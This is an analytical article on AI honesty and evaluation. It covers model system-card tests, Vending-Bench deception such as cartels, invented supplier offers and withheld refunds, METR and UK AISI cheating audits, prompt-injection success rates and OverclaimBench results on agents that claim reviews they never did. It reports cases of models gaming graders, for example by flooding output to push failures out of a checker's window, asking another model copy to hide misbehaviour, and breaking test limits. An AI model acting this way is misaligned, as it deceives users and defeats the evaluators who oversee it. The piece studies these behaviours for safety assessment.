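In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The figure seems to come from a test of code summaries in the model's system card. Anthropic took records of coding sessions that had gone partly wrong, where, for example, some tests still failed or the assistant had left out a feature the user wanted. It then added a message asking the model to summarize its work, sometimes complimenting it on a great job. Anthropic didn't ask about problems, so an honest model had to raise them itself.

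Opus 4.8 left out the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, although the percentages differ by a factor of about 7.5. If the announcement's "four times" figure refers to the same test, the rate for Opus 4.7 was about 15%.

For this test, Anthropic placed sessions in the conversation as if Opus 4.8 had produced them, though it had not. It may be easier for a model to criticize work it didn't produce. The sessions were also shorter than many of the real ones in which models hide failures.

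Opus 4.8 did very well on several related tests. In one, the existing code mishandled broken measurements, for instance by counting them as zero, and Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported the resulting false numbers. In another, the model had to trace a value through several files to discover that one function silently capped it. Opus 4.8 always found the cap, while Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time. This second test measures thoroughness more than honesty, because a model that overlooks the cap is mistaken and isn't hiding anything. Anthropic describes all these tests as relatively simple, and less informative about the long tasks where such failures are most likely.

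The gains were smaller on the more general tests. On the public part of MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 but did no better than the older Opus 4.5. It also did worse than Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was by far the less honest of the two when summarizing code. When a prompt referred to an attachment or earlier conversation that didn't exist, Opus 4.8 was slightly more likely than Opus 4.7 to invent the missing material, though the difference could be due to chance.

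Anthropic's main worry was that Opus 4.8 had begun to think about its graders. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also found very rare attempts to get past graders during internal use. In one of these, a second language model checked the last 400 kilobytes of a session for failing tests and told Opus 4.8 to keep working. Opus 4.8 decided that the checker was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output that the earlier failures were no longer in the last 400 kilobytes.

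Anthropic found no general increase in bad behaviour alongside the thoughts about graders. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had review a draft of the assessment, pointed out that Anthropic had not tested specifically for a model that behaves well in order to do well in training. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally measure this better. This matters because, in the experiments with o3, a model's honesty changed greatly depending on what it believed its grader wanted.

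### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 on four sets of factual questions without web access. On all four, it gave the fewest wrong answers of the six Claude models compared. Anthropic says this was mainly because the model abstained when it was uncertain, not because it knew more.

Anthropic compared the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is the same as a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. By this measure, Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on two sets and slightly behind on the other two, SimpleQA Verified and an internal set called 100Q-Hard. None of the differences was statistically significant.

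These results imply that Opus 4.8 gave fewer right answers than Opus 4.7 on SimpleQA Verified and 100Q-Hard. The number of right answers equals the net score plus the number of wrong answers, and both were lower for Opus 4.8. Anthropic shows the breakdown only in a chart, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the older model got 50 questions right and 30 wrong, its net score would be 20. If the newer model got 20 wrong and had a net score of 19, it would have 39 right answers, which is 11 fewer than the older model even though its net score is only one point lower.

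Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 score about the same when the penalty for a mistake is 1, so Opus 4.8 would suit a user who would set a higher penalty, and Opus 4.7 would suit one who would set a lower penalty.

The loss of accuracy didn't affect the scores Anthropic used to present the model, because none of the four question sets is in the system card's main table of results.

### Benchmark scores that rose or barely changed

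Most of the scores in that table rose. These are some of the results for both models, including tests from elsewhere in the system card:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 57.9% |
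| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo rating) | 1753 | 1890 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), without tools | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The coding gains are large enough to matter, although some SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty. Opus 4.8 at its lowest reasoning effort matched Opus 4.7's best score on the benchmark, which Opus 4.7 reached at its highest effort. SWE-bench Pro runs the submitted code, so a more candid summary could not change the score.

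GDPval-AA and HealthBench Professional are more relevant to the worry that graders mark down answers that express doubt, and Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.7 on both. Its 137-point lead on GDPval-AA means it should win about 69% of comparisons with Opus 4.7. Graders may still have marked it down for expressing doubt, but not enough to cancel the improvement in its work.

The drops in the table are small. The 0.6-point drop on GPQA Diamond is about one of its 198 questions. The drop was somewhat larger on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks. Opus 4.8 succeeded slightly more often per attempt than its predecessor, but the share of tasks completed in all three attempts fell from 52.8% to 48.1%, or from 57 tasks to 52.

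### Vending-Bench 2

The large fall came on *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how well AI agents can run companies. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. It finds suppliers through web searches, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

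A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email or trade with each other.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. Under its instructions, the model's primary goal is to maximize profits, and only this balance counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model so far has made about a quarter of that.

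Deception can make the model money in this simulation. A supplier may lower its price if the model claims to have a competing offer that doesn't exist, and the model keeps the money if it promises a refund but never sends it. Competitors who agree to fix prices can all charge more. But the model cannot raise its score by exaggerating its success, because the simulation calculates the balance itself.

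### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, especially at the maximum setting for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 also behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Price fixing was the only one of these practices Opus 4.8 engaged in, and it did so less often.

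Most of the faults Andon lists are ordinary business mistakes, which suggests that Opus 4.8 didn't make less money simply because it stopped using deception. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there even when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

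Greater honesty might partly explain only one of Opus 4.8's faults, its poor negotiation. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lying about other offers gives a model an advantage in negotiation. Andon doesn't estimate how much of the difference came from lies and how much from skill or persistence.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model was then easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging bad conduct.

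To make Opus 4.8 more honest, Anthropic removed training that had taught useful skills along with bad habits, and the model lost some of both. Its performance fell because of the lost skills, not because being honest made it a worse trader. This resembles a loss of ability more than a refusal to use a forbidden shortcut, so telling Opus 4.8 that it may lie would probably not make it better at recognising a fraudulent wholesaler.

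The removed training doesn't account for the whole fall at the Max effort setting, because Opus 4.8 had the same training at the High setting and earned almost twice as much there. Andon found that the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem) at Max as at High, so it ran out of space and had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon suspects this made it forget important details. Opus 4.7 didn't have this problem, and earned more at Max than at High.

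At High, the gap between the two models was $2,184, compared with $7,945 at Max. Andon's leaderboard gives a margin of error of $1,181 for Opus 4.7's result at Max. If both models' results at High had margins of that size, the gap would be about 1.3 times its margin of error, so chance could account for part of it. Anthropic may have a much smaller loss to explain than the headline figures suggest.

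### Resistance to hidden instructions

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to some prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the attack succeeds if the model obeys it. This table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. The last two columns show the success rates with the extra detectors that Anthropic adds to most of its agent products.

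| Type of task | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with detectors | Opus 4.8 with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Computer use, up to 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Web browsing, per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

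The worst result was on computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. The attacker eventually succeeded in 7 of 14 test cases against Opus 4.8 and only 1 against Opus 4.7. The browsing result looks better, but it probably makes Opus 4.8 appear safer than it was, because the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic states in its summary that the detectors close the gap between the models in practice. That is true of browsing, but on coding and computer use the attacks still succeeded more often against Opus 4.8.

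The removed training covered resistance to adversarial agents, so it might also have protected Opus 4.7 against prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't make this connection and points instead to a trade-off with false alarms, since Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack. A model that treats less of what it reads as suspicious will interrupt fewer legitimate tasks but also follow more hidden instructions. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, but under either one, the weaker resistance wouldn't be a direct effect of honesty.

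### Balance and conduct in other models

Andon has tested many other models on Vending-Bench 2, so we can check whether models that behave better usually have lower balances. The table combines Andon's leaderboard from September 2026 with its descriptions of how the models behaved. The balances come from single-player runs, but some of the misconduct took place in the arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
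|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels, lies about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Price cartels, lies about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No misconduct |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (Max), $5,787 (High) | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten (below $7,343) | More price-fixing, lies to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Price cartels, invented supplier offers |
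| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No collusion, but lies to suppliers and refuses refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, keeps goods it didn't pay for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and competitors, refuses most refunds |

*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) cites GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as models that score well without misconduct. Astra never lied and had the highest balance. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers, made about $1,100 less. That gap is close to Astra's margin of error, so it doesn't show that honest models earn more, but Astra's result does show that a model can get a top score without lying.

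Claude Fable 5 is a counterexample in the other direction, because its conduct was worse than Opus 4.8's and its balance was still modest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a step back toward the earlier models and describes how it rationalized its behaviour. According to NeuronFeed, a site that summarizes AI news, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in Andon's tests, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally prone to forming cartels would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

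The Opus models fit the idea of a trade-off better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 all behaved badly and earned at least $8,000, while Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Opus 5 joined or proposed price cartels in all six of its arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's balance alone, which is $2,094.

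Single-player and arena results can differ. Opus 4.7 earned $3,413 more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone, but GPT-5.5 won when they competed, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who contrasted GPT-5.5's clean tactics with Opus 4.7's lies and refusal to pay refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon's own description of GPT-5.5 supports his point about its conduct.

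A single lie can still be profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which cut the cost of each soda by 26%. An honest model would have needed another way to get the lower price, and GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that other ways exist, at least for a more capable model.

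Newer models are not always more honest outside the simulation either. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Such omissions can conceal a failure to finish a task. The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was in the opposite direction.

### Why comparisons of releases cannot isolate honesty training

Developers change many things between releases, including the training data, the reward systems and the amount of computation, and they rarely publish the effect of each change. Opus 4.8's 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro therefore doesn't show whether honesty training lowered the score. It might have had no such effect, or it might have taken away two points while other improvements added seven.

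Removing the business training comes closest to a change with a known effect, because Anthropic identified it and described its consequences. But Anthropic has not published results for a version of Opus 4.8 that kept this training, so the published results don't show how much of the drop in balance came from removing it rather than from longer reasoning or other changes.

The benchmarks also change, so a newer model's score may not be comparable with its predecessor's. Finance Agent, which tests research on company filings, has a second version that is substantially harder than the first. On the second version, Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5%. Opus 4.7 had scored 63.4% on the first version, so comparing that score with Opus 4.8's 53.9% would wrongly suggest a decline of almost ten points.

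For the system card, Anthropic reran older models on some benchmarks to keep the comparison fair. On BrowseComp, it blocked more websites that might leak answers and changed how the models handle long sessions. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, it fixed a faulty zoom tool and raised the limit on how much a model can write per turn. Anthropic found that it had previously underreported its models' OSWorld scores. The scores in the older models' original announcements don't reflect such corrections.

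Reasoning effort makes comparisons even harder. More effort usually gives a higher score, so developers tend to quote results at the maximum setting. On Vending-Bench 2, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 was more than three times as large at the maximum setting as at High.

The change in honesty is equally difficult to measure, because the newer model may simply be better at recognising a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examined an early version of Opus 4.8, asked models to distinguish real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks. Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time and Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time. If a model behaves more honestly when it suspects a test, getting better at recognising tests would raise its honesty scores without changing how it treats users. Anthropic reduced Opus 4.8's internal signs of test awareness and saw only modest changes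 in behaviour, so test recognition is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

A developer's tests and outside tests can also give different results. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models days before reports that it had formed cartels in the arena. Both findings can be correct, because a model can deceive less often in general and still deceive frequently when lies are profitable and the instructions mention only profit.

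### Whether deception in a simulation counts as dishonesty

Nobody loses money in Vending-Bench 2, because the suppliers and customers are simulated. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware of this. In one run, it considered whether an agreement on prices counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. A person who bluffs at poker is not usually called a liar, and the same excuse could apply to a model that regards the exercise as a game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a real business.

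Price-fixing is misconduct, but it doesn't require a model to say anything it doesn't believe, because cartel members can be open with one another. Refusing a refund isn't dishonest either, unless the model claims to have paid it. The conduct column in the table therefore covers more than honesty, and a model such as Opus 5.5 can stop colluding without becoming more truthful.

The false offers are harder to excuse. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This excludes memory errors, which are common in such long runs. In one case, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a list of prices it said its previous distributor had charged, each about 79% of what it had actually paid. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.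 These statements contradicted what the model believed and were meant to mislead the supplier, so they meet MASK's definition of a lie.

The lie may also count as dishonesty towards the user, depending on what the user would accept. The model didn't hide its method from Andon, since it described the false prices openly in its reasoning and notes. An owner who cared only about profit might approve. But in a real business the lie could damage the owner's reputation, and the models' instructions didn't force them to lie. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did the same job without lying.

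Lying to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 is only indirectly linked to overclaiming, because a model that does so may still report its work accurately to its user, and the benchmark doesn't test those reports. Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.7 is more closely linked, because training meant to make that model a better trader contributed to dishonest behaviour. If habits learned in negotiations spread to reports for users, deception in a simulation is a warning sign even when it harms no one.

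Opus 4.8's cleaner record in the simulation might not last in a setting with no apparent risk of punishment. When it turned down a chance to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty built into the simulation. In one case, it reasoned that raising prices together was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rejected collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

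## Independent audits of cheating and unfinished work

METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not settle on a score, because the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR marked the cheating (METR, 2026). Other outside testers have since examined how models reach their results and whether the models' reports match what they did.

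### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the measure is not how long the model can keep running. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

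METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
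| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But this may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some BrowseComp problems honestly when Anthropic reran it on them without the leaked answers.

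Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. It also produces an estimate of nearly seven working weeks, extrapolated from tasks that were all far shorter.

Discarding the runs left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The estimate could also be too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it would otherwise have failed, because the remaining tasks would be easier.

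METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

Whether evaluators count cheating as success or failure would also determine how honesty training appears to affect a model. Suppose OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to stop cheating and its abilities stayed the same. Its measured time horizon could fall to a small fraction of its old value if cheating had counted as success, but should stay the same or rise if cheating had counted as failure, since some of the honest attempts that replaced cheating would succeed.

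METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

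The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

### Attempts to cheat in the UK institute's tests

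In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compares cheating in five models. The models took cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. These tests require hacking, but only within set limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to take a shortcut. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

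A language model checked the full record of each run for cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but it can still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The technology news site The Decoder gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
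|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, not just its capability. A sample of five models from two developers is too small to reveal anything but a strong relationship, but the result gives no reason to think that developers must make a model less capable to make it cheat less.

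The rates count attempts to cheat, successful or not, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in its published scores.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models described the action but called it acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model that believes it stayed within the rules is honest when it says so, but its answer won't alert the evaluator to a problem. OpenAI's confession training had the same weakness.

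The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating step. In other cases, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. These findings come from the other three models, because AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

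### Coding agents that left files unopened

An agent can also mislead its user without breaking any rule, by skipping part of the work and not saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to test for this. They asked 12 coding agents to do five reviews, each covering at least 100 files: three code reviews, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team based on its backlog.

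The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The files for each review fit within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so a lack of space could not explain incomplete reviews by those models. The prompts did not encourage shortcuts and included a request for each agent to report how it chose what to review.

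A program checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. It was deliberately lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted skipping them, left this unmentioned or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading in either of the last two cases.

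| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
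| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

Each model made 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and made 40 runs. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, a forum post of November 2026, gives the rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs as about four in five.

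The models misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed this or claimed to have read everything. A test that counted only false statements would have rated Grok 4.6 the most honest model in the table despite these omissions.

OpenAI responded to false claims by o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a tedious task unfinished. OverclaimBench didn't test versions without this training, so its results can't show whether the rate would otherwise have been even higher.

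These rates shouldn't be applied to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Differences between models may partly reflect the software each one ran in.

### Whether overclaiming causes the missed defects

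The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. They then counted how many each agent reported.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, so the difference is not good evidence that overclaiming makes an agent's work worse.

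Whether the agents had read the evidence explains the misses better. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The high miss rate among honest agents doesn't mean that honesty made them careless, because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were also harder to find.

A second experiment comes closer to a causal test. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models on the same reviews in two conditions, with 600 runs in each. They told the agents to work alone in one condition and to give substantial parts of the review to subagents (copies of a model that work under the main one) in the other.

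| | Working alone | Using subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| False claims of a complete review, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The agents found more defects when they read more, but they were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. False claims fell by half across all runs, mostly because the agents left fewer reviews incomplete. The misleading share in the last row is higher, but the two columns cover different sets of reviews, so they aren't directly comparable. Subagents may have helped the agents finish the reviews they would otherwise have been most likely to report honestly as incomplete.

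The results suggest that skipping files causes most of the extra misses and that overclaiming hides them. Overclaiming still does harm, because a user who knows that 40 files remain unread can ask for another pass or check the files themselves.

Overclaiming could also contribute indirectly, through training. If a grader can't tell a finished review from a convincing claim of one, a model can earn the same reward with less reading. Smyth and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the behaviour but did not test it. A test could train two copies of a model on the same reviews. The grader would check the record of one copy's work but see only the final report from the other.

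If a score counted only the defects found, an agent would not lower its score by admitting that it had left some files unread. A grader that sees only the report might still prefer an agent that found the same defects but falsely claimed to have read everything.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it still read less than half of the lines. Agents also sometimes read a defect without recognising it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the wrong step in its correct form and approved the proof, claiming to have checked it line by line. OverclaimBench doesn't count that claim as overclaiming, because the model had opened the file.

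### False reports in everyday coding

Serious misreporting appears to be much rarer in everyday use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work.

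By comparison, 55% of all OverclaimBench runs ended in a misleading report. Zhang counted only severe cases, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap, even a single unopened file. Many real sessions are also probably short requests that an agent can finish easily. The two figures are therefore compatible, and Zhang's lower figure is the better guide to how often an ordinary user will receive a serious false report.

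### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026) reported the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol).

Other models did far worse, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. iAfrica gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Gray Swan's announcement doesn't mention that model, so the leading model's exact rate is uncertain.

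This range is much wider than the one AISI found, but AISI tested no models from xAI or Google. Cheating rates also depend on how tempting and easy it is to cheat on a given test, so a 4% rate on one test can't be compared with a 9% rate on another. Opus 5.5 rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, although it lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2.

Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with them. It says it funds its public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings. Its partner Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but not the reward-hacking test. iAfrica lists Nvidia's own open models among the worst performers on that test.

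### Tests that an honest model cannot pass

Most of these audits need a person or a language model to judge whether a model cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this in ImpossibleBench (2025), a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a list sorted from smallest to largest while the test expects the reverse. No code can satisfy both, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. Smyth and colleagues note that a program can therefore identify the cheating.

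A lower pass rate is therefore better, and the best possible rate is zero. The right response is to notice the contradiction and report it. However, the pass rate measures how a model behaves when honest success is impossible, and the model might cheat much less often when it can solve the task properly.

Ordinary benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. The model it was testing kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. An honest report that the test was broken would have scored zero, just like any other failure.

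Broken tasks can affect the rankings in a popular benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of which have tests that reject every correct solution. Two models each solve 60 of the 70 sound tasks. The first reports the 30 broken tasks as faulty and scores 60%. The second adjusts its code to pass the tests for 12 of them and scores 72%. The first model scores 12 points lower even though it is just as good at software engineering and more honest.

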